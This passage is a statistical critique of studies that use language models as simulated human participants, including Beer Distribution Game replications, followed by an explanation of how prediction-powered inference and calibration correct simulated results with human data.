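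The bullwhip effect appeared in every team. Sharing inventory information significantly reduced order variance in all four single-model teams (Mann–Whitney test). Jiang and colleagues write that models "may offer a sensitivity advantage, revealing clearer signals of treatment effects". They propose simulation as a complementary way to test theories when human data are inconclusive, but say the implications need further work. A short conference version, *Cognitive Heterogeneity and Behavioral Biases in Multi-Stage Supply Chains* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), reports the significant reductions but omits this caution.

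The table sets their published results beside the human ones. The figure of 128 simulated participants comes from multiplying 32 games by four stages.

| Sample | Participants per condition | Average order variance (SD), no sharing | Average order variance (SD), sharing | Median, no sharing and sharing | Mann–Whitney p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original students | 44 | 32.6 (35.2) | 21.7 (23.0) | 17.3, 13.2 | 0.056 |
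| Dallas | 124 and 136 | 8,434 (27,620) | 4,347 (21,671) | 20.5, 17.6 | 0.221 |
| Wisconsin | 112 | 1,148 (6,609) | 4,647 (22,490) | 30.9, 19.8 | 0.048 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 128 | 39.4 (65.1) | 20.2 (29.9) | 18.7, 11.1 | <0.001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 128 | 29.4 (63.5) | 17.7 (27.0) | 12.3, 9.5 | 0.042 |
| GPT-4.1 | 128 | 58.5 (89.9) | 40.4 (71.4) | 23.1, 20.7 | 0.044 |
| GPT-5 | 128 | 31.4 (46.1) | 13.7 (9.1) | 13.9, 11.9 | 0.018 |

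### Where the smaller p-values come from

Jiang and colleagues describe the simulated order variances as much lower and more stable than the human ones. This is true when the comparison is with the averages and standard deviations from Dallas and Wisconsin, which a few outliers dominate. But the original students, the only human sample without extreme outliers, were less variable than the models. Without information sharing, the students' order variances had a standard deviation of 35, compared with 46 to 90 for the four models.

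The standardised effect sizes, recalculated from the published means and standard deviations, also show little sign of greater sensitivity. Cohen's d is 0.37 for the original students, compared with 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.24 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.22 for GPT-4.1 and 0.53 for GPT-5. Only GPT-5 has a clearly larger effect than the students. Its pooled standard deviation is 33, slightly above the students' 30, so its larger d comes entirely from a bigger difference between the two conditions.

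Sample size explains most of the contrast with the original study. DeepSeek-V3's effect gives a t of 3.0 with 128 participants per condition, but with 44 it would give about 1.8, close to the students' 1.7. The same is true of the ranks. If the students' 62% chance had come from 128 players per condition, the two-sided Mann–Whitney p-value would have been about 0.001 instead of the published 0.056. Most of the benefit of the larger study could therefore have come from recruiting more students.

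The Dallas and Wisconsin samples were nearly as large as the simulated ones, so sample size cannot explain much of the difference there. Outliers are not a good explanation either, because they have little influence on a rank test. Converting the simulated p-values into chances, as with the human ones, gives at least 61% for DeepSeek-V3, 56% to 57% for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1, and 58% to 59% for GPT-5. The ranges allow for one-sided or two-sided p-values. Three of the four models are close to the combined human figure of 57%.

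Comparing p-values alone is misleading here too. Information sharing lowered GPT-4.1's median order variance by 10% (p = 0.044), but the Dallas median by 14% (p = 0.221).

Part of this gap may come from comparing one-sided tests with two-sided ones. Recalculating the Mann–Whitney values requires the individual results, but Jiang and colleagues also report t-tests on the averages, which can be recalculated without them.

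| Sample | t, recalculated | Two-sided p-value, recalculated | One-sided p-value, recalculated | Published p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original students | 1.72 | 0.089 | 0.044 | 0.089 |
| Dallas | 1.33 | 0.184 | 0.092 | 0.184 |
| Wisconsin | −1.58 | 0.116 | 0.94 | 0.116 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.04 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.92 | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.029 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.78 | 0.076 | 0.038 | 0.067 |
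| GPT-5 | 4.26 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.001 |

All three human p-values are clearly two-sided, while both DeepSeek p-values fit a one-sided test. GPT-4.1's published p-value lies between the recalculated one-sided and two-sided values, closer to the two-sided one. GPT-5's is larger than both, perhaps because the researchers reported anything below 0.001 as 0.001.

The Mann–Whitney tests may well be one-sided too. Jiang and colleagues label another table of Mann–Whitney results as one-tailed, and they quote the one-sided 0.028 for the original students beside two-sided values for Dallas and Wisconsin. If all four simulated values are one-sided, the two-sided values would be 0.084 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.088 for GPT-4.1, 0.036 for GPT-5 and below 0.002 for DeepSeek-V3. With two-sided tests throughout, the results would then be significant for two of the four models and one of the three human samples.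 With one-sided tests throughout, they would be significant for all four models, the original students and the Wisconsin sample.

Every analysis here, human or simulated, counts the four stages of a supply chain as separate observations, although each player's orders affect the others. This is a form of pseudo-replication, because the 128 simulated participants come from only 32 games and the 44 original students from 11 teams. If order variances within a game had a correlation of 0.2, DeepSeek-V3's t would fall from 3.0 to about 2.4 and DeepSeek-R1's from 1.9 to about 1.5. The true correction could be smaller, because the ordinary tests also don't account for the large, predictable differences between stages, and this makes their standard errors too big.

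A better analysis would give each game a single score. For example, a researcher could take the logarithm of each player's order variance, so that one absurd order cannot dominate the score, and average the four logarithms. The test would then compare 32 games with 32 games.

### What else the sharing condition changed

In the human experiment, sharing only added a chart, whereas the simulated conditions also differed in their instructions. Without sharing, the prompt tells each agent to decide "solely based on your own local state". With sharing, it contains the inventories and a request to use them "to make globally optimal decisions", and a reminder before each order asks the agent to review the information thoroughly.

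The request for globally optimal decisions matters because the two experiments gave participants different goals. In both conditions, the students earned more when their whole team had low costs. Jiang and colleagues describe their agents as minimising their own individual costs, and the prompt before each order mentions only "the cost". The request may therefore have changed the agents' goal in only one condition. An agent that tries to help the whole chain has a reason to order steadily even if it learns nothing from the inventories.

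The same problem affects another of the paper's findings. Jiang and colleagues report that models behave selfishly without shared information but not with it. The prompts alone could have produced this difference, since they direct agents' attention to their own position in the first condition and to the whole system in the second.

Two more conditions would separate the explanations:

| | Told to use local information | Told to make globally optimal decisions |
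|---|---|---|
| Own inventory only | Run by Jiang and colleagues | Missing |
| All four inventories | Missing | Run by Jiang and colleagues |

If order variance fell as much in the top right cell as in the bottom right one, the request alone would explain the result. The instructions in the bottom left cell would need slightly different wording, because agents could not consult four inventories and also rely only on their own. They could, for example, tell agents that they may use all the information shown. The closest match to the human experiment would give agents the team's cost as their goal in both conditions and vary only whether they see the inventories.

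The simulated games were also shorter, at 20 weeks compared with 48 in the original, although Jiang and colleagues describe 20 weeks as consistent with earlier studies. Katok and Hyndman list demand figures for 48 weeks and do not include a shorter game among their departures from the original. Given the delays in the human game, a change in the retailer's orders takes at least six weeks to affect the orders that reach the manufacturer. Six weeks is 30% of a 20-week game and 13% of a 48-week one. A short game therefore gives more weight to the opening weeks, when players are still adjusting their initial stock, and less to the later weeks, when information about other stages should be most useful.

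It is unclear whether the simulated players faced the same delay. The paper's equations include it, but the prompt template appears to give each agent its customer's order "for this round". The printed prompts also don't state that demand lies between 0 and 8, although the theoretical prediction of no bullwhip effect assumes that everyone knows this. The students could see that range on a board throughout the game. The program fills in a description of the agent's current state, which might contain the missing information.

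### Other simulations of the same game

Zhang and colleagues kept closer to the human experiment and mostly failed to reproduce its result. They ran 11 teams per condition for 48 weeks and asked every agent to minimise the team's total cost in both conditions. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini reproduced the human result. DeepSeek-V3, which gave the strongest Mann–Whitney result in Jiang and colleagues' study, did not.

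Small samples explain some of these failures. With 44 simulated participants per condition and a one-sided threshold of 0.01, the test would detect an effect as large as the combined human one only about 11% of the time. But a small sample cannot explain why sharing made some models' orders more variable. Zhang and colleagues also ran a one-sided test for each stage, in which a p-value near 1 strongly suggests an effect in the wrong direction. LLaMA-8B and Qwen-7B had p-values of at least 0.998 at all four stages.

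The results by stage also differ from the human pattern.

| Model | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.008 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.094 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.039 |
| GPT-4 | 0.002 | <0.001 | 0.972 | 0.998 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.008 | 0.300 | 0.578 | 0.803 |

Among people, sharing helped distributors and manufacturers most. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 improved near the customer instead, and GPT-4's distributors and manufacturers became much more erratic. Croson and Donohue's explanation is that shared inventories help the upstream stages to anticipate orders, and these two models show no sign of that. GPT-4o mini improved at every stage and is the only one of the 11 models to do so. (The appendix also lists LLaMA-70B as significant overall, with a p-value of 0.004. The printed test statistic implies about 0.02, which would fail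 the 0.01 threshold.)

Another simulation also found no clear effect. According to Jiang and colleagues, Samuel Kirshner's earlier replication with GPT-4 gave a Mann–Whitney p-value of 0.573.

The opposite results for DeepSeek-V3 are especially informative because both studies used nominally the same model. The studies differed in the goals they gave it, the length of the game and the instructions about shared information, and Jiang and colleagues also asked it to reason step by step. The published data cannot show which of these differences matters. But a researcher who had seen only one of the studies would have drawn a confident and possibly wrong conclusion about how DeepSeek-V3 itself responds to sharing, even before trying to generalise to people.

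Teams of language models are not always stable either. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues had models play the game repeatedly under identical conditions. With many earlier models, costs were about ten times as high as those of human teams and varied between runs by 13% to 46% of the average. Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases. Even when customer demand was the same in every run, orders varied between runs, and they varied more at each stage further from the customer. Long and colleagues call this the "agent bullwhip".

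Newer models did much better. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut total costs by 70%, and the best set-up, which used a small Qwen model, had costs up to 80% lower than those of student teams. This helps a firm that wants to automate its orders. However, the bullwhip effect in this game comes from ordering mistakes, so when a model avoids them, shared information has little left to correct.

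### Erratic partners as a cause of the effect

In most experiments, variation in responses makes the treatment effect harder to see, but in the Beer Distribution Game the outcome is how much a player's orders vary from week to week. A model that orders more steadily than people is therefore behaving differently, not providing a more precise measurement of the same behaviour. For example, DeepSeek-R1's median order variance without information sharing was 12.3, lower than the original students' median even when the students could see all the inventories.

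One theory also treats variation in other players' decisions as a cause of the bullwhip effect. In *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, Croson, Donohue and colleagues call this cause coordination risk. Each player's results depend on three partners whose decisions are hard to predict. A player who suspects that a supplier will make mistakes may order extra beer as protection, which makes the supplier's job harder. This can happen even if the player trusts the supplier's motives and doubts only their ability to order well.

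The researchers tested the theory in four steps. They first removed every other source of uncertainty by fixing customer demand at four cases a week and telling every player. The game started in balance, so each player only had to keep ordering four cases. Orders still swung up and down, and many players said in questionnaires afterwards that they could not predict what their teammates would do.

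In the second experiment, the researchers publicly announced the best ordering rule, so all players knew that their teammates knew it too. In the third, computer programs followed this rule in the other three roles, leaving one human player with perfectly reliable partners. In the fourth, players started with extra stock to protect them against one another's mistakes. Orders became more stable in all three experiments, but most players still underweighted the supply line, so distrust of partners can be only part of the explanation.

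If coordination risk contributes to the effect in people, a simulation with steadier partners removes some of the cause along with the noise. Sharing inventory information might help people partly by reassuring them that their supplier has enough beer. We can learn little about this process from a significant effect in a team of models unless the models also order extra because they distrust their partners, and none of the simulations tested whether they do.

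Jiang and colleagues fitted a regression similar to Croson and Donohue's and found that all of their teams underweighted the supply line. They also ran two programs trained by reinforcement learning, which learned by trial and error from rewards in the game, without any human text. These programs too amplified orders and underweighted the supply line. Jiang and colleagues treat the programs mainly as less flexible alternatives to language models, but the result suggests that finding both patterns in a language model is weak evidence that it reasons like a person.

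A version of Croson and colleagues' third experiment would be a more direct test. A researcher could put one language model in a chain with three programs that follow the best rule, and tell the model this in half of the games. Deliveries and incoming orders would follow the same rules in both conditions, so any difference in the model's order variance would come from what it was told about its partners. If the model ordered more steadily when told, coordination risk would be a plausible explanation for its behaviour. If telling it made no difference, the effect of sharing inventories in that model would probably have some other cause. The published experiment changed both the partners and what players knew about them, so the same comparison would have to be run with students to show how large the difference should be.

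## Correcting simulated results with human data

Researchers can use human responses to check whether a simulation is accurate. They can also use them to estimate the model's average error and remove it, a method Hullman and colleagues call statistical calibration. This produces an estimate of how people behave without requiring the strict conditions for using a model's uncorrected responses.

### Correcting an average

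The best-known method is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The researcher recruits n people and records details about each before the experiment, such as age, occupation and attitude to risk. The model then responds once as each of these people, which gives n pairs of human and simulated responses. It also responds as N other people from the same population who don't take part in the experiment.

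Write Y for a person's response and f for the simulated response of the same person. The average human response equals the average simulated response minus the model's average error:

E[Y] = E[f] − E[f − Y]

The N extra responses give an estimate of the first term, and the n pairs give an estimate of the second:

estimate = (average of the N simulated responses) − (average of simulated minus human in the n pairs)

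Suppose 10,000 simulated participants order 11.2 widgets on average. For 100 real participants, the model predicts an average of 11.3, but they order 11.9. The model's average error is −0.6, so the corrected estimate is 11.2 + 0.6 = 11.8. This is 0.1 lower than the real participants' average because the model predicts that they order 0.1 more than the population they come from. If every prediction were 3 widgets higher, both simulated averages would rise by 3 and the estimate would still be 11.8.

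Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance of this estimate:

σ_f²/N + σ_e²/n

Here σ_f is the standard deviation of the simulated responses and σ_e that of the model's errors. Adding simulated participants shrinks only the first term. If σ_f is 6, σ_e is 8 and n is 100, the second term is 0.64. The first is 0.0036 with 10,000 simulated participants and practically zero with a million, so the standard error is about 0.80 in both cases. Only the paired sample provides an estimate of the model's average error, and with 100 people that estimate is imprecise.

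### The limit on the gain

If people's responses have a standard deviation of 10, the 100 people alone would give a standard error of 1, so the correction helps in this example. But it can make the estimate less precise than the human data alone if the model predicts individual responses poorly. The errors have a standard deviation of 8 only if the correlation r between people's responses and the model's predictions for them is 0.6. If r were 0.2, the variance of the errors would be 100 + 36 − 2 × 0.2 × 10 × 6 = 112, which is more than the responses' variance of 100.

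A later version of the method avoids this by giving the predictions a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (average of the N simulated responses − average of the n paired simulated responses)

With λ = 0 the simulation has no influence, and λ = 1 gives the original formula. The variance is now:

σ_Y²/n + λ²σ_f²(1/n + 1/N) − 2λrσ_Yσ_f/n

This is lowest when λ = rσ_Y / (σ_f(1 + n/N)), where it equals:

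(σ_Y²/n) × (1 − r² × N/(n + N))

As N grows, the last fraction approaches 1 and the variance approaches σ_Y²(1 − r²)/n. A researcher would get the same variance from n/(1 − r²) people without any simulation, so simulation increases the effective human sample by a factor of at most 1/(1 − r²). This maximum is 1.33 for r = 0.5 and only 1.04 for r = 0.2.

| Correlation r | Effective sample from 100 people, with 1,000 simulated participants | With unlimited simulated participants |
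|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 | 104 |
| 0.35 | 113 | 114 |
| 0.5 | 129 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 180 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 379 | 526 |

Ten simulated participants per human participant provide 91% of the possible reduction in variance. If people's average response rises in a straight line with the prediction, no other method can use the same predictions to reduce variance further in large samples.

The gain depends on r and not on how little the simulated responses vary. If a model's responses are all pulled halfway towards their average, their spread halves, r stays the same and the best λ doubles, so the corrected estimate doesn't change. The low spread that makes an uncorrected simulation look so sensitive therefore doesn't improve the corrected estimate. A model that gives the same answer for everyone contributes nothing, and raising the temperature to imitate human spread usually lowers r by adding noise.

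Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, recommend averaging several replies for each simulated person because random variation between replies hides the differences that the model predicts between people. Suppose those predicted differences have a variance of 4 and the random variation has a variance of 12. The predicted differences then make up 25% of the variance of single replies, but 77% of the variance of ten-reply averages. Averaging ten replies would therefore raise a correlation of 0.2 with human responses to about 0.35.

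### Correcting a treatment effect

To estimate a treatment effect, the researcher corrects the average in each condition separately and then takes the difference. A single correction for both conditions would miss errors that run in opposite directions, as GPT-4's did in the widget task. Those errors reduced the treatment effect to 1.5 widgets, compared with 1.98 among the original students. Correcting each condition separately adds back the missing 0.48.

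This equals the human result and has the same standard error, 0.36. Zhang and colleagues' prompt contained no personal details, so the model could not predict which students would order more. The two simulated averages in the formula with λ therefore differ only by chance, and the simulation adds no information. To gain anything from the correction, a researcher has to collect details about participants that help predict their responses.

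If both conditions have many simulated participants, the variance of the corrected effect is:

σ_A²(1 − r_A²)/n_A + σ_B²(1 − r_B²)/n_B

The correlations are calculated across people within each condition. They are easy to confuse with the much higher correlations between predicted and observed treatment effects, such as Hewitt and colleagues' 0.85. A model could predict every treatment effect perfectly and still have a correlation of zero within conditions.

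The correction makes a large difference in the earlier example, where people showed an effect of 2 with a spread of 10 and the model showed an effect of 3 with a spread of 4. Suppose there are 50 people and 500 extra simulated participants per condition, r is 0.5, and the simulated effect among the paired participants happens to be 3.4. The best λ is then 1.14, and the corrected effect is 2 + 1.14 × (3.0 − 3.4), or about 1.5.

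| Estimate | Treatment effect | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 2.0 | 2.0 | −1.9 to 5.9 |
| Simulation alone | 3.0 | 0.25 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| Corrected | 1.5 | 1.8 | −1.9 to 5.0 |

The simulated result alone is highly significant, but the corrected result is as inconclusive as the human one. The correction also protects against effects that exist only in the model. If people showed no effect, the corrected estimate would be zero on average, and about 5% of tests would be significant, as in an ordinary experiment.

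A model can also respond as the same simulated person in both conditions. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package*, describe seven estimators, three of which use the difference between these two responses. Anything that shifts a simulated person's answers equally in both conditions cancels out, so researchers need fewer simulated participants, but the error from the human data remains.

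Random assignment allows an even simpler method. The model predicts each real participant's response from details collected beforehand, and the researcher adds the prediction to an ordinary regression as a control variable. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) cites work by Arbour and colleagues showing that this can improve precision and is guaranteed not to reduce it. The method requires no extra simulated participants.

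### Gains in published studies

Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) call an experiment that combines human and simulated data a mixed subjects design. Hullman and colleagues report that Broska et al. added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas. The effective sample rose to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13%, so about 78 simulated decisions added as much information as one more human decision. If the formula for an average applies, r was about 0.35, and unlimited simulation would have raised the effective sample only to about 11,400.

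*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) applied the same kind of correction to two large social surveys, with 100 human responses as the reference. The correction increased the effective sample size by at most 14%, which also implies an r of about 0.35.

Better models should raise these figures, but only up to a limit, because people are not perfectly consistent. In the survey data that Ahn and colleagues used, about 61% of the variance between people was stable. A model that perfectly predicted only the stable part would have an r² of 0.61 and multiply the effective sample by about 2.6. Jessica Hullman, in *Validating language models as study participants*, expects only modest gains in psychology for this reason. She expects larger gains when models label texts, since trained human coders have usually reduced their disagreements beforehand.

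Current models are far below that ceiling. In Ahn and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4.1 predicted 4.4% of the variance, which would increase the effective sample by about 5%. A simple regression on the same records predicted 9.0%, which would increase it by about 10%. The predictions used in the formulas don't have to come from a language model, so a researcher should check whether a regression on the same details does better.

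### Learning the correction from past experiments

All of these methods need human participants in the experiment the researcher wants to analyse. Technology companies constantly run A/B tests, which are randomised comparisons of two versions of a product. They would like to avoid using real customers because each test takes weeks and may expose customers to a worse version. A company with many past tests can learn from them how simulated responses relate to human ones, then apply that relationship to a simulation of a new test.

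Persson and colleagues, who work at Spotify, set out the assumptions behind this approach. They borrow from medicine, where researchers sometimes use a surrogate, such as a blood test, in place of an outcome that takes years to observe. The simulated response Y* is the surrogate here. Past human data give the calibration function:

μ(x, y*) = E[Y | X = x, Y* = y*]

This function gives the average human response for people with characteristics x whose simulated response is y*. The researcher uses it to convert every simulated response in the new test, then compares the average converted responses in the two conditions.

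The method requires surrogacy, meaning that once we know a person's characteristics and simulated response, knowing the condition does not further help predict the human response. Suppose that when a model predicts an order of 11 widgets, people order 11.5 under own financing but 10.5 under customer financing. The calibration function would convert both predictions to about 11, so the corrected estimate would omit this one-widget difference. In a computer simulation by Persson and colleagues, the corrected estimate missed about 40% of any effect that was not reflected in the model's prediction.

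Calibration also requires comparability: the relationship between simulated and human responses must be the same in the new test as in the old ones. A researcher can test surrogacy on past experiments by checking whether the calibrated predictions are right on average in each condition. If they aren't, that counts against surrogacy, but passing the check doesn't show that surrogacy will hold for a new treatment.

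Persson and colleagues applied the method to an archive of headline tests that the website Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. They selected 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not. GPT-4o mini predicted the click rate of each headline ten times, and the researchers averaged the predictions. They learned the calibration function from other tests in a set of 3,603.

| Estimate | Effect of a question, in clicks per 1,000 views | Share of the human effect |
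|---|---|---|
| Human | −1.16 | 100% |
| Uncorrected simulation | −0.45 | 39% |
| Linear calibration | −0.56 | 48% |
| Random forest | −0.79 | 68% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.72 | 62% |

The last two rows come from flexible machine-learning methods, whose estimates are still about a third smaller than the human effect. Persson and colleagues describe these methods as closing the gap because their estimates don't differ significantly from the human one. That is too generous, since the difference has a standard error of about 0.31 clicks and the test could easily have missed an error of half the human effect.

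Headlines are also an unusually favourable case. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* calls the data near-ideal because the outcome is a click or no click, the treatments are similar pieces of text, and language models have learned from vast amounts of text about what makes headlines engaging. The archive also contains thousands of tests of a single type, whereas most companies' tests are more varied.

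Hut and Masoero, who work at Amazon, simulated 67 past marketing tests. Each simulation used 1,000 simulated customers, each based on a real customer from the original test and shown both versions. The simulations got the direction of the effect right in 70% of the tests but greatly exaggerated its size. They also sorted the results into harmful, inconclusive and worth launching. The simulated category matched the real one in 41% of tests, with a standard error of 6 percentage points, which is not clearly better than the 33% expected by chance.

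Their correction uses data from before each test instead of past experiments. The model first predicts how often customers click when they see the existing version. The researchers fit a curve that converts these predictions into the customers' actual click rates, then apply it to the simulated test. In 16 of the tests, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 77, making the typical error about nine times smaller.

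This result may be less impressive than it sounds. Suppose the real effect is 1% and the simulation predicts 10%. The squared error is 81, while a forecast of no effect has a squared error of 1, an 81-fold improvement without any simulation. Since most of the real effects were small, a correction that merely shrank every prediction towards zero would also do well. Hut and Masoero don't compare their method with a forecast of zero. The curve also contains no information about how people respond to the new version, and because it always rises, it will seldom correct a prediction in the wrong direction.

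The uncorrected effects were too small in the Upworthy tests and too large in the Amazon ones, so a researcher can't rely on a general correction, such as halving every simulated effect.

### When the correction fails

Calibration from past experiments is least reliable for a new kind of treatment. Suppose that in past tests of wording, the human effect was always 40% of the simulated one. A simulated effect of 5 for a new payment system would be corrected to 2. But people may respond to having the money in their account, which no earlier test involved, and the true effect could be 0 or 6. More simulated responses would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error. Prediction-powered inference avoids this problem because it uses human data from the new experiment.

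The method needs enough human participants because its confidence intervals rely on large-sample approximations, and choosing λ and estimating the effect from the same few people can introduce bias. The usual remedy for this bias is cross-fitting, in which the researcher uses each half of the sample to choose λ for the other half. In the paper that accompanies their software, van Loon and Kanopka derive estimators that are unbiased even in small samples, but an unbiased estimate from 10 people is still very imprecise. As Hullman and colleagues point out, a researcher who has recruited enough people to estimate the model's error well may no longer need the simulation.

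The human sample must also represent the population that the claim is about. Suppose students order 11.7 widgets on average, and the model predicts 11.4 for the students and 10.4 for managers. If the extra simulated participants are managers, the formula with λ = 1 gives an estimate for managers of 11.7 + (10.4 − 11.4) = 10.7. The difference of one widget between the groups comes entirely from the model, and no human data correct it. If students and managers differ only in known characteristics, the researcher can give more weight to students who resemble managers. Otherwise the study needs some human managers.

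Changes to the model cause a similar problem. Companies update and replace their models, and Spotify warns that a calibration function may no longer be valid after six months, even if the model's name hasn't changed. The paired and extra simulated responses therefore have to come from the same model version, with the same prompt and settings.

The choice of set-up is less risky in a corrected simulation than in an uncorrected one. Cummins found that 252 defensible set-ups gave very different results. With correction, a bad set-up only lowers r and wastes the simulated data, provided the researcher fixed it in advance. A researcher who tries many set-ups on the main sample and keeps the one with the most attractive corrected effect loses this protection.

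### How many people to recruit and what to report

The researcher should start with the smallest treatment effect that would matter for the theory, in the outcome's own units, and not take it from the simulation. A pilot study then provides the human spread and r. Miller (2025), in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, describes the same order of work in an account of Broska's method, with a small study of people and a matching simulation before the main experiment. With many simulated participants, the earlier sample-size formula for 80% power becomes:

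n per condition ≈ 15.7 × (spread / effect)² × (1 − r²)

Suppose the smallest important effect in the widget task is 0.9 widgets and people's average orders have a standard deviation of 1.8. Without a simulation, the study needs 63 people per condition. With one, it needs 61 if r is 0.2, 56 if r is 0.35 and 48 if r is 0.5.

Small pilots give imprecise estimates of r. If the true value is 0.2, a pilot with 30 people will typically give anything from −0.17 to 0.52. A researcher who got 0.52 would recruit only 46 people per condition and have about 69% power instead of 80%. It is safer to plan with a value near the bottom of the confidence interval, or with r = 0 if the interval includes zero.

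The budget matters too. In an example by van Loon and Kanopka, a researcher has $5,000, each person costs $5 and each prediction costs one cent. Spending everything on 1,000 people gives a standard error of 0.060. The best mix, 970 people and 7,500 simulated participants, gives 0.043, equivalent to recruiting about 1,900 people. But these predictions were generated by adding noise to the true responses, and their correlations with those responses were roughly 0.64 and 0.77. With the correlation of 0.35 implied by the moral dilemmas, the same mix would give a standard error of about 0.057, equivalent to recruiting fewer than 1,100 people.

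For a company, the right number of people also depends on the cost of a wrong decision. Persson and colleagues suggest choosing the number that minimises the cost of the pilot plus the expected loss from a wrong launch. If a wrong launch would cost $50,000 and each participant costs $1, adding 1,000 people is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a wrong launch by more than 2 percentage points. A company has the most reason to add people when the treatment is unlike anything it has tested before.

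A published study should report the human, simulated and corrected effects in the outcome's own units, each with its confidence interval. It should also report the numbers of real and simulated participants, r and λ in each condition, how the researchers recruited people, the model version and settings, and every set-up they tried. Researchers should name their main estimate before collecting the data, because the human and corrected results can lead to different conclusions. In van Loon and Kanopka's demonstration, the true effect was 0.3. The 200 people alone gave a significant estimate of 0.50, while the corrected estimate was 0.18, which was closer to the truth but not significant.
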